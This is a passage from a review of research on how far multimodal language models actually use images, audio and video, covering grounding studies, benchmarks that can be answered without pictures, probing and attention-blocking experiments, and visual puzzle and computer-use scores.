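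They conclude that text prepares a model for pictures in two fairly separate ways. Reasoning learned from text carries over to questions about pictures, whichever image encoder the model has. Perception, such as noticing a small object or reading a label, depends more on the encoder and on later training with pictures. The statistical evidence for this division is moderate. Across 105 models, scores on the two perception-heavy groups of questions had a correlation of 0.37, and scores on the two reasoning-heavy groups had a correlation of 0.33. There was almost no correlation between perception and reasoning scores.

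The early levelling-off is the more important result. If a text-only model mainly lacked descriptions of the visible world, adding more should have kept helping.

### Rating 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and models rate words. The human ratings came from two large surveys that share 4,442 words. In one, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses, including awareness of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body.

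The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (OpenAI) and PaLM and Gemini (Google) nearly the same questions. Questions about a model's own experience kept getting the reply that it had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

In 16 of 28 comparisons (four models on seven non-sensory qualities), a model's ratings agreed with an individual person's about as well as two people's ratings agree with each other, or better. This was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, and all six involved GPT-4. A second analysis compared whole profiles of ratings, and the models again matched people less well on the senses than on the non-sensory qualities. The OpenAI models did even worse on actions, while Google's did about equally badly on the senses and actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement than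 about what they perceive, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

They then tested whether training on images helped. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM only from text. If the images helped, the newer models should improve most on qualities that correlate with vision. In the human ratings, a word's visual strength has a correlation of 0.69 with how easy the word is to imagine, but only 0.01 with how strongly people experience it through taste. The strength of a quality's correlation with vision accounted for 70% of the variation across qualities in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

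### Asking 1,400 questions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. They tested 30 models on over 1,700 items, including 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses. One question asked whether frying fish is louder than steaming it, and another asked whether your elbows are above or below your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69% right, and a group of graduate students got 86%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the totals are weak evidence about current ones.

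The more lasting evidence comes from matched pairs, each consisting of a text-only model and a vision-language model that developers built from it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the text-only model and then for the one with vision.

| Pair | Visual questions | Other senses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.6 | 32.6 → 35.3 | 52.4 → 57.6 | 38.3 → 41.6 |
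| Mistral-7B and LLaVA-1.6 | 31.4 → 35.9 | 71.9 → 70.0 | 43.0 → 45.6 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.9 → 41.7 | 73.1 → 74.3 | 49.4 → 51.0 |
| Qwen2-72B and Qwen2-VL-72B | 52.8 → 54.5 | 86.3 → 87.5 | 62.3 → 63.9 |

The average gain is 2.32 points. It is somewhat larger on visual questions (2.7 points) than on the rest (1.4), as expected if pictures were responsible. With 1,000 visual questions, chance can easily move a single score by a point or two, but scores rose in all four pairs. Model size made a much larger difference, with the text-only Qwen2-72B beating the text-only Qwen2-7B by 13 points. Qwen-Max, also text-only, had the highest score on the visual questions, 61%.

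Models had the most trouble with visual questions about space. On questions about symbols, many of which involve rotating them or cutting them in half, people scored 93% and GPT-4o-mini 37%. No model correctly identified which way the bottom half of a 3 opens when you cut it across the middle. On fine distinctions between colours, people scored only 66% and GPT-4o-mini 57%.

### Why the two studies disagree

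Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vision. GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5 in many ways, and the companies disclosed too little about how they trained their models for outsiders to separate the causes, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

Xu and colleagues' own figures also suggest that something besides pictures contributed to GPT-4's improvement. They measured, in standard deviations, how far a model's agreement with individual people fell short of people's agreement with one another. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this shortfall went from 1.44 to −0.47 for vision, but it also went from 2.79 to 0.05 for taste, which no picture conveys directly. Between PaLM and Gemini, the shortfall for vision only went from 2.10 to 1.79. In a supplementary test, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. Xu and colleagues take that as support for their general pattern, but DeepSeek-V3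 is text-only, so the result is also evidence against attributing GPT-4's success to images.

Yang and colleagues' pairs come closer to a controlled experiment, but they test the effect of adding modest visual training to a finished language model. LLaVA-1.5, the predecessor of the LLaVA models in the table, was trained on only 1.2 million examples with pictures. In a separate task, Yang and colleagues checked whether a model's vector for "small" was closer to "little" than to "big", and did the same for hundreds of other words. CLIP scored highest on visual words, at 75%, but did worse than several text-only models on words for the other senses. CLIP's text encoder was trained alongside pictures from the start, so earlier or heavier visual training may have a larger effect.

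The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen2-VL went through a more elaborate three-stage process than the LLaVA models and gained less. The pairs are also imperfectly matched, since Qwen2-VL-7B was trained to follow instructions and the Qwen2-7B in the table was not. Compared with the instruction-tuned Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B leads by 5.9 points on visual questions instead of 1.9, but trails by 3.6 points on the other senses instead of leading slightly.

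The two studies also measure different things. A rating requires only a rough idea of how much people use their eyes for something, while Yang and colleagues' hardest questions require working out where things end up after a turn or a fold. Captions rarely describe such changes, so a model can train on millions of captioned pictures and get little practice at working them out.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) combines a task like Xu's with model pairs like Yang's. It compares how text-only models and their vision-language counterparts rate nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, taste and emotion. The text-only Qwen3-8B had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.70, compared with 0.52 for its vision-language counterpart. At the smaller 4B size, the figures were 0.51 and 0.46. Xu and colleagues' result would lead one to expect the vision-language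 models to do better. However, the paired models may also differ in other training, and an average over 14 dimensions could hide a gain on the visual ones.

Ratings also may not measure contact with the senses at all. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found that when GPT-4o-mini rated how visual words are, its ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though the model accepts images. They then trained it further on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. On words from a separate test set, the correlation rose above 0.8 for seven of the eleven senses and body parts. Further training on questions and answers had much less effect on the ratings. So training on survey ratings of a few thousand words, with no new pictures, can make a model look far more "embodied" because it has learned to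 predict what people report about their senses.

Adding pictures to a finished language model therefore seems to raise its scores for knowledge of how things look by a few points, and the larger gains Xu and colleagues found are probably due in large part to GPT-4 being a better model overall. It is harder to find out whether training on pictures from the beginning does more because, as Chlapanis and colleagues point out, the leading models now learn from several kinds of data together and have no text-only versions to compare them with.

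### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth also have to learn about colour without seeing it. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision understand and respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. But Yang and colleagues cite Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), whose blind participants had significant difficulty grouping and sorting animals by colour.

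These findings are compatible. Conversation can teach someone that orange resembles red, or that colours fade, without teaching them the colour of every animal, because sighted people have little reason to tell each other that a hippopotamus is grey. The captions of the luggage scene in LLaVA's training data left out the number of people for much the same reason.

The comparison supports the view that language carries a lot of knowledge about colour, but it is a poor guide to how models acquire that knowledge. Blind people can touch and hear the animals and ask questions about them, and they need far less language than models do. A person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, by one estimate that Xu and colleagues quote. Perhaps pictures add little to large models because so much text already contains most of the same information. If so, pictures should help more when text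 is scarce.

### Pictures for small models

The smallest track of BabyLM, a research competition, limits models to about 10 million words, on the order of what a child hears. The organisers also ran a track for models that learn from images but have since dropped it. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) reports that most entries in that track failed to beat the baselines, and that training on pictures sometimes made models worse at language, partly because captions are such limited prose.

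Bylinina therefore supplied the pictures before any text. A language model's word vectors normally start as random numbers. For each word that labelled parts of pictures in several public collections, Bylinina instead ran those parts through an image encoder and used the average of the results as the word's starting vector. The model was then trained on text as usual.

Visual starting vectors had no consistent effect on tests of grammar. On a standard test of what objects are like, they added 1.3 points on average and helped in all nine versions of the experiment. Bylinina then built a more targeted test with pairs of sentences such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green", where the model should assign the true one a higher probability. The models with visual starting vectors scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher across three training runs, and the advantage was largest for colour.

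The data don't show that words with pictures improved more than words without them. The words that label pictures are mostly common ones, and common words may gain for other reasons. Once Bylinina adjusted for frequency, pairs of nouns with and without visual vectors improved about equally, by 1.2 and 1.0 points. Another test, using computer-generated pictures of 1,155 rarer words, showed no benefit, but it was a poor test because the vectors for those words were nearly identical to one another.

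By the end of training, each vector bore little resemblance to its starting value, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15. But the words kept some of their original visual arrangement relative to one another. The correlation with that arrangement was 0.31, compared with 0.10 in models that had learned the same words from text alone. So the pictures contained structure that 10 million words of text didn't supply, and some of it survived long training on text. Even words like "the" and "every", which got vectors from all the scenes whose labels contained them, became slightly easier to predict.

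### Words learned from pictures alone

Pictures may carry some information about language, much as text can carry second-hand information about sights. Gjølbye and colleagues tested this with DINOv3, a family of image encoders trained without captions or labels. They printed 1,481 words and names on 96 background photographs. They then subtracted the vector of a matching image with scrambled lettering from each image's vector, leaving the encoder's response to the word itself.

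In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60% of country names had their capital among their ten nearest neighbours, out of more than 1,500 candidates. The figure was 55% for CLIP, which, unlike DINOv3, learned from captions, and almost zero for the older DINOv2 models. In one of the two DINOv3 models, more than half of the 200 printed words tested, such as "tiger", had vectors closer to the average photograph of their own category than to that of any of 999 others. This result held when Gjølbye and colleagues used only photographs without detectable writing. Performance on synonyms was much worse, at 10% or less, compared with around 70% for text encoders.

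Berlin's appearance doesn't show that it is the capital of Germany. The DINOv3 models may have learned such links from words that appear together inside their training images, which came mainly from public Instagram posts and many of which presumably contain writing. Gjølbye and colleagues don't determine the source. If the links come from writing, "image-only" training includes some learning from text, and comparisons with text models can't treat it as purely perceptual.

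### Words with nothing to picture

Pictures should help least with words like "justice" and "theory", which name nothing visible. People still connect such words to experience. Someone asked about art might mention a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. Chlapanis and colleagues repeated two psychological studies of these associations with 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to list properties and situations associated with abstract words, and sorted the answers into categories such as sensory experience, emotion, social life and verbal association.

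The models gave many more verbal associations than people do and mentioned emotions and inner states less often. Models and people also differed in which words drew each kind of answer. No model's correlation with the human pattern exceeded 0.38, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

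But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked for ratings instead, the best model reached a correlation of 0.76, compared with an estimated human limit of 0.87. On the words common to both tasks, models achieved 78% of the human limit for ratings but only 32% for free answers. So models can report that a word relates to emotion when asked, but emotion appears much less in their free answers.

Adding vision didn't narrow the gap between models and people. Qwen3's vision-language versions did slightly worse than the text-only ones at 4B and clearly worse at 8B. Post-training appears to account for a little of the gap, since two models with only pre-training came moderately closer to people and mentioned inner states more often. But these two models needed extra worked examples to follow the task, and the examples may have influenced their answers.

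## When a model is shown a picture, does it use it?

If you show a model a photograph of a banana and ask what colour it is, the model will probably say "yellow", and will probably be right whether or not it used the photograph. Researchers call an expectation learned from text, such as that bananas are yellow, a *language prior*. The tests in the last section mostly left pictures out. In tests that include them, a model may answer correctly from a language prior, which can make the picture seem useful even if the model didn't use it.

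Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because the encoder may have dropped the relevant detail or the language model may have received it and not used it. A score on a visual benchmark (a fixed set of test questions about pictures) therefore depends on whether the encoder's output contains the relevant information, whether the language model uses it, and whether the questions need the pictures at all. Researchers can separate these factors by examining the vectors, interfering with the picture while the model answers, and removing the picture.

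### Answers about pictures that aren't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants 200 questions about images, without attaching any images or telling the models that they were missing. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to crowd scenes. GPT-5 also judged the replies. A reply counted as a "mirage" unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed some doubt. Averaged over the categories, the models confidently described non-existent pictures more than 60% of the time.

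Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both listed features that supposedly identified the tissue. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro was asked to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with no image supplied. It reported diseases much more often than normal results, and heart attacks and melanomas were among the most common diagnoses.

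A routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence made things worse, raising the rate to 90–100% for most models. The models pointed out the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt undid most of that improvement.

These results show that models from 2025 were bad at recognising that a picture was missing. Every question implied that there was one, and models presumably get little practice in training with attachments that fail to arrive. This is a serious fault in a system that patients might use, but it doesn't tell us what a model does with a picture that it has received. (Models also describe objects that aren't in the pictures they do receive, and a later section discusses preference tuning as a remedy.)

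### What the scores are worth without the pictures

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated what they call a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

The models kept 70–80% of their scores on average. For individual benchmarks the figure ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

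The ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is because it doesn't account for lucky guesses. Without the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 (47.9%) of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with pictures. With the images, it scored 76.0%, so its mirage score is 63%. But guessing at random among the four options would score 25%, and subtracting that from both figures gives 22.9/51.0, or 45%. The distortion is larger for yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the radiology benchmarks. A model that scored 75% there with images and guessed at random without them would get a mirage score of 67%.

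Asadi and colleagues also report that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the amount the images added. Their own counts don't quite support this. In a later step, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32%) without images and scored 68.8% with them, so the images added 37 points.

Even so, 48% on MMMU-Pro is far above chance. To see how far a model could get on text alone, the researchers trained a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

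A model with no access to X-rays must have relied on patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were worded, such as which findings tend to be the right option. It had studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, which the radiologists presumably had not. So the result discredits the benchmark as a measure of vision, but it isn't evidence that the radiologists or the multimodal models weren't using the X-rays.

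Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This method misses some of them. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when it got this instruction than when nobody mentioned the missing image. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did worse with the instruction in 23, better in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it is openly guessing, but they acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. The instruction to guess might simply make the model more cautious.

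Their remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. The table gives each model's accuracy with images, first on the full benchmark and then on the remaining questions.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
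| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

The removal of about three quarters of the questions doesn't mean that three quarters were answerable without the pictures, because some correct answers were lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right $1 - 0.75^3 = 58\%$ of the time. Models tend to favor the same answers, so luck accounts for less than that, but still for a lot.

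The top row of the table is good evidence that the models do use pictures. None of the three could answer these 428 questions without the images, and with them they got 67–73% right. The images hardly helped on the microscopy questions that remained, since guessing among five options would get 20% right. (B-Clean keeps the questions where a model's expectations point to a wrong answer, which helps explain how GPT-5.1 could fall below chance.) Ability with one kind of picture is therefore weak evidence of ability with another. Asadi and colleagues "do not claim that models never use images", but their results show that ordinary benchmark scores overstate how much of a model's success comes from vision.

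### How many questions need their pictures?

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, checked 18 widely used benchmarks containing 23,250 questions in total. Five models from different companies answered each question eight times without its picture. They got 66.7% right on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Some questions can be answered from general knowledge. Somebody who knows what hawks eat doesn't need a diagram of a food web to work out what happens to hawks when the mice die. In other cases the wording of the options reveals the answer.

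The researchers removed any question that the models answered correctly more than half the time without the picture, or more than 80% of the time if it was a yes-or-no question. This eliminated 9,465 questions, or 40.7%. They also removed questions that nearly every model got right with the picture, and 1,569 defective questions, which left 7,262. Only 15.7% of MMMU passed all three filters, compared with 96% of ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles.

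Average scores fell by 20.3% on the remaining questions, but this figure mixes the effect of blind answers with that of dropping easy questions. The ranking of the 27 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. So the usual benchmarks may rank models fairly well but give a poor measure of how well each one uses pictures. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 66.8%. It scored 82.3% on diagrams and documents but only 40.4% on visual logic, such as finding the rule behind a pattern.

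In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) found much less blind answering. They took 540 pictures from 21 public benchmarks, kept the original questions, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new ones for each picture. Six fairly small open models got 40–69% of the original questions right with the pictures and only 5–9% without them. On the new questions, they also scored only 1–9% without the pictures.

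The two results don't have to conflict. A score of 1% is far below what guessing would earn on multiple-choice questions, so either most of the questions must have required written answers or the models must often have declined to answer. Small models also have less knowledge to use in place of the picture, and Singla and colleagues didn't test the larger closed models without images.

Gemini wrote some of their questions by rewording the original question and others from the picture alone. Every model did worst on the second kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 64.6% to 31.6%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues treat this drop as a sign that models rely on the wording of familiar questions. But these questions were also harder, at 4.07 on a five-point scale compared with 2.50 for the originals, and human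 reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers in the key. The comparison with and without pictures is better evidence, and it shows that the models used the pictures on these questions.

Test writers can check for this problem while writing questions. For *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, a benchmark about Polish language and culture, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) rewrote or dropped questions that models could answer without the image. They also tried showing models the image and the answer options without the question, to catch options that were too obviously right or wrong. Nearly 30% of the images came from the annotators' private collections, so models could not have seen them in training. The best of 16 models still answered 71.45% of the questions correctly.

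### Distracting a model with a caption

A language prior could still matter when the model has a picture and needs it to answer the question. *MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by looking for questions that a model answers correctly from the picture but gets wrong when the picture comes with an irrelevant caption.

One of their items pairs a painting of a scene from Greek mythology with a caption that describes the abduction of Helen. The question is what colour the flag on the mast is (pink), which the caption doesn't mention. To make sure that each answer could come only from the picture, the researchers kept a question only if a strong model got it right with the picture, both with and without the caption, and wrong with the caption alone. This eliminated about three quarters of the candidates. Two human annotators checked a sample of the rest and confirmed that nearly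 all of them met the standard.

Across seven open models, adding the caption flipped 3.4% to 13.6% of the answers that had been right from the picture alone. The model that was best at answering from pictures alone had the lowest flip rate, and the worst had the highest. The effect came partly from the caption's content, since replacing the caption with filler of the same length always reduced the flips.

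Pictures can also distract these models from text. On a second set of questions, with harder reading passages, Zhou and colleagues measured how often an irrelevant picture made a model change an answer it had got right from text. For four of the seven models, pictures distracted from text more than text distracted from pictures. The reverse was true for two, and one had no clear difference. The models were generally easier to distract in whichever medium they were weaker. So these models, which have at most 8 billion parameters, seem to neglect pictures more because their vision is weak than because they have a fixed preference for words. Audio models can similarly attend to the transcript and neglect the voice, as the next section describes.

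### Details that the model has but doesn't use

In 2024, leading models failed at geometry that most people find trivial, such as telling whether two circles overlap or counting the points where two lines cross. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested where the failure occurred by training linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the vectors from the image encoders of two small models. The probes solved both tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, so the encoders had kept the information, but the language models weren't turning it into correct answers. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that on some perception-heavy tasks, the information is also present inside the language model.

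In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer the explanation that models are much better at using visual details that have names. In their task, a model gets two pictures. One point is marked in the first picture, and the model has to choose which of four marked points in the second picture matches it. Some points have ordinary names, like the pedal or seat of a bicycle, while others have none, like the place where the handlebars meet the stem. The researchers also used common shapes and random squiggles, and famous and unknown faces.

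They compared the model's answers with its internal vectors. To get an answer from the vectors, they took those for the marked region in the first picture and found which of the four regions in the second had the most similar ones. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. Random guessing would score 25%.

| What the model has to match | Best accuracy of its answers | Accuracy from its internal vectors |
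|---|---|---|
| Object parts with names | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Object parts without names | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 86.1 |
| Famous faces | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 74.1 |

The gap between the columns is larger for unnamed things in every case. Reasoning in words lowered accuracy on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%. The model had no names for the squiggles, so it described them loosely and sometimes wrongly, then matched the descriptions.

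The comparison somewhat favors the vectors, because the researchers reported results from the model's best-performing layer and told the procedure exactly which regions to compare, while the model had to find the marks itself. But these advantages can't easily explain why names make such a difference, since the marks are the same in both cases.

To check that the model really was converting pictures into words, Shahgir and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which finds the word that a vector inside the model would produce if the model stopped there. As the vectors for a star passed through the layers, the nearest words went from "triangle" to "pointed" to "star". Nothing similar happened for squiggles. They measured how distinct two objects were in words with the Jaccard distance between their sets of words, $A$ and $B$:

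$$D_J(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one shape's vectors give "star", "pointed" and "polygon", and another's give "circle", "round" and "polygon", the shapes share one word out of five, so the distance between them is 0.8. Two squiggles that both give only "polygon" and "line" have a distance of 0, so a model that relies on words can't tell them apart.

The researchers then taught models made-up names for the squiggles, which raised their accuracy and made the vectors more distinct in words. Training directly on the matching task raised accuracy further but left the vectors less distinct in words than teaching names did. These models had apparently learned to compare the pictures directly. The reliance on names therefore comes from training rather than the models' design, and more training can change it.

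This habit is roughly what one would expect from training on captions, which may mention a bicycle's pedal but hardly ever the joint between two of its tubes.

### Cutting off the picture partway through

A more direct way to test whether a model uses a picture is to cut off its access to the picture while it is answering. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, another open model. As a language model processes each token, it draws information from earlier tokens through connections called attention. The researchers blocked the connections to the image tokens from a chosen point onwards, left everything the model had already computed in place, and measured how much accuracy fell. Quigley and Maynard use a similar approach to measure whether a mechanism currently contributes to success.

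When the model had to count coloured objects and give only a number, it needed the picture while it processed the question, and blocking the picture after that made no difference. When it reasoned step by step, it still needed the picture while it wrote. On simple computer-generated scenes, blocking the picture after 32 tokens of the answer reduced accuracy about two thirds as much as blocking it near the start, and blocking it after 64 tokens reduced accuracy only a little. The same contrast between short answers and reasoning appeared with real photographs.

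Whether the model needs the picture apparently depends on whether the text already contains the relevant facts. In one task, the model first identified which quarter of a scene contained the only yellow star, and then had to count the green objects in that quarter. The answer to the first question ("lower left") doesn't mention any colours, so the model still needed the picture for the second. When the researchers supplied a description of the scene that listed every object's colour, blocking the picture had no overall effect. It did have an effect when the description left out the colours.

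The model can also supply these facts itself. Blocking the picture before the model had written down the relevant colours lowered its accuracy, while blocking it afterwards had no measurable effect overall. The researchers also swapped the model's stored image information for that of an otherwise similar scene with some objects recoloured, so that the correct count was different. The swap shifted the model's answers towards the new count when it was made before the model had written down the colours, but not when it was made afterwards.

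This is very clear evidence that the model uses the picture, because random disruption could lower accuracy but wouldn't push answers towards the number that is right for a different picture. The result also suggests why models can seem to ignore a picture late in a long answer. They may have already written down what they needed from it.

The model also retains some visual information that doesn't appear in its text. Osaka and colleagues made it continue from the same 64 tokens of an answer under two conditions. When the model had been able to use the picture while processing the question, blocking the picture after those tokens lowered accuracy from 87% to 81%. When it hadn't, blocking the picture lowered accuracy from 80% to 66%. The experiments with swaps and with the moment of writing cover only this model and artificial scenes, though a second model, InternVL3-14B, behaved similarly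 in several of the other comparisons.

### Puzzles that children can solve

The most convincing test of vision is a question that nobody could answer without the picture. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 such questions of 22 types, based on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. They include finding the odd one out among similar drawings, following a tangled line to its end, matching an object to its shadow, and counting blocks in a stack. Two experts had to agree that each answer was unambiguous and came largely from the picture.

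When the benchmark appeared in January 2026, adults scored 94.1% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. Gemini's score was about 20% behind that of six-year-olds in a pilot study. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. On counting 3D blocks, the best model scored 20.5% and people scored 100%.

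These scores were soon out of date. In July, Kimi (2026), the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K3, published a comparison in which models could write and run Python code while they worked on the puzzles. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 90.5%, within four points of the adults, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.9% and Kimi K3 at 85.7%.

Part of this rise comes from letting models run code, which they can use to crop and enlarge a region, measure distances in pixels or trace a line by its colour. The open model Qwen3.8-27B scores 65.7% on BabyVision without code and 85.6% with it, according to Qwen's model card. Enlarging a region spreads its details over more image tokens, which should help with the problem described earlier, the loss of fine detail inside a single token. A model that solves a puzzle this way is certainly using the picture, but it relies less on what its encoder can pick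 up from the first view.

Models have also improved without code. Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, scored 28.9%, less than half Qwen3.8-27B's score. Some of the gain may come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 similar questions to study the effects of training, and other developers could easily do the same. So a score close to the adult average on BabyVision doesn't guarantee that a model matches adults in basic vision generally.

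Other tests in Kimi's comparison give reason for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score on Kimi's in-house benchmark of basic visual skills, with 59.7%. On ZeroBench, Claude Fable 5 solved 23% of the puzzles in at least one of five attempts without code, and 46% with code.

The newest models' scores are also uneven, but they are rising quickly. The page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work, lists scores on the company's test of specialised charts, such as contour maps and traders' candlestick charts. Gemini 4 Argon got 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to the adult average on BabyVision with code, got 45%.

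Counting, long a standard example of what these models can't do, has also improved. In *Qwen3.7 Plus vs Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), a comparison by Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, Qwen3.8 Max scored 81.1 on counting and Qwen3.7 Plus scored 50.0. On drawing boxes around objects, which requires locating them exactly, the scores were 76.7 and 60.1. Qwen3.7 Plus also costs about a tenth as much per question, so a few months of progress doesn't explain the whole gap.

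### Operating a screen

Models now also use pictures to control computers. The model receives a screenshot and outputs an action, such as a click at a certain position. It then receives a new screenshot and repeats the process until it finishes the task or stops without finishing.

Qwen3.8-27B completes 84.3% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use, according to Qwen's model card. It scores 81.9% on AndroidWorld, which uses phone apps, and 64.8% on WebArena-Verified, which uses websites. Qwen3.6-27B scored 63.9%, 70.3% and 48.8% on the same tests. The model card doesn't include human scores, so we can't tell from it how close the model is to a competent office worker.

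Success at computer tasks is hard to explain by language priors alone. A model may have learned from text that the command for saving a file is usually in the File menu, but it can't learn from text where that menu is on the current screen, or that a dialogue box has just covered it. Clicks in the wrong place usually achieve nothing, and a task may involve dozens of steps, so a model that guessed at each one would rarely reach the end.

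However, the scores don't measure only vision, because some systems for controlling computers also give the model a text list of the buttons and other elements on the screen, or let it type commands instead of clicking. To find out how much the screenshots contribute, researchers would have to remove or alter them, as Asadi and Osaka did with their pictures.

A model using a screen also gets feedback on its mistakes, which it doesn't get when answering a benchmark question. If it clicks on a button that isn't there, the next screenshot will usually show that nothing happened, and it can try again. But a model that describes an X-ray that failed to upload won't be corrected unless somebody checks.

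## What do sound and video add?

A transcript of somebody saying "I'm fine" is the same whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears, but a recording can capture the difference. Video can show how one moment leads to the next, which even a large collection of photographs leaves out. To test whether models actually use this extra information, researchers have altered or removed the sound or video, much as they did with pictures.

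### What a recording adds to its transcript

Many voice assistants are pipelines: one program transcribes the caller's speech, a language model reads the transcript and writes a reply, and another program speaks the reply aloud. A pipeline like this can't respond to tone of voice, because the transcript leaves it out. Transcription can drop other sounds too. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) reports that a transcription program dropped 35 of 36 second voices from test calls, and 11 of 13 background events such as a beeping medical monitor.

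A model that takes in audio directly does receive these sounds. To measure how much it gets from them, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, gave 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same questions with different inputs. Call a model's accuracy $O$ with the original recording, $T$ with a synthetic voice reading out the transcript, $A$ with the written transcript, and $AO$ with the transcript and the recording together. Two differences then estimate what the recording contributes beyond its words:

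$$S = O - T \qquad\qquad H = AO - A$$

$S$ also reflects differences between natural and synthetic speech, and $H$ depends on how well a model combines text with sound. Because these flaws are different, a pattern that shows up in both measures is fairly trustworthy.

| What the question is about | Open models (average): accuracy, $S$, $H$ | Gemini 3.1 Pro: accuracy, $S$, $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| The words | 76.9, about 0, about 0 | 90.2, about 0, about 0 |
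| The whole recording (speaker, emotion, scene) | 46.7, 9.8, 8.0 | 75.3, 27.7, 23.8 |
| Patterns within it (stress, intonation) | 33.5, 3.1, 2.7 | 75.4, 26.4, 22.6 |

Gemini's accuracy on stress and intonation falls from 75.4% to 49.0% when a synthetic voice replaces the original one, so it was clearly using cues in the original recording. The average open model's accuracy falls only from 33.5% to 30.4%, so it gets little more from a real voice than from a synthetic one reading the same words.

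### When the voice contradicts the words

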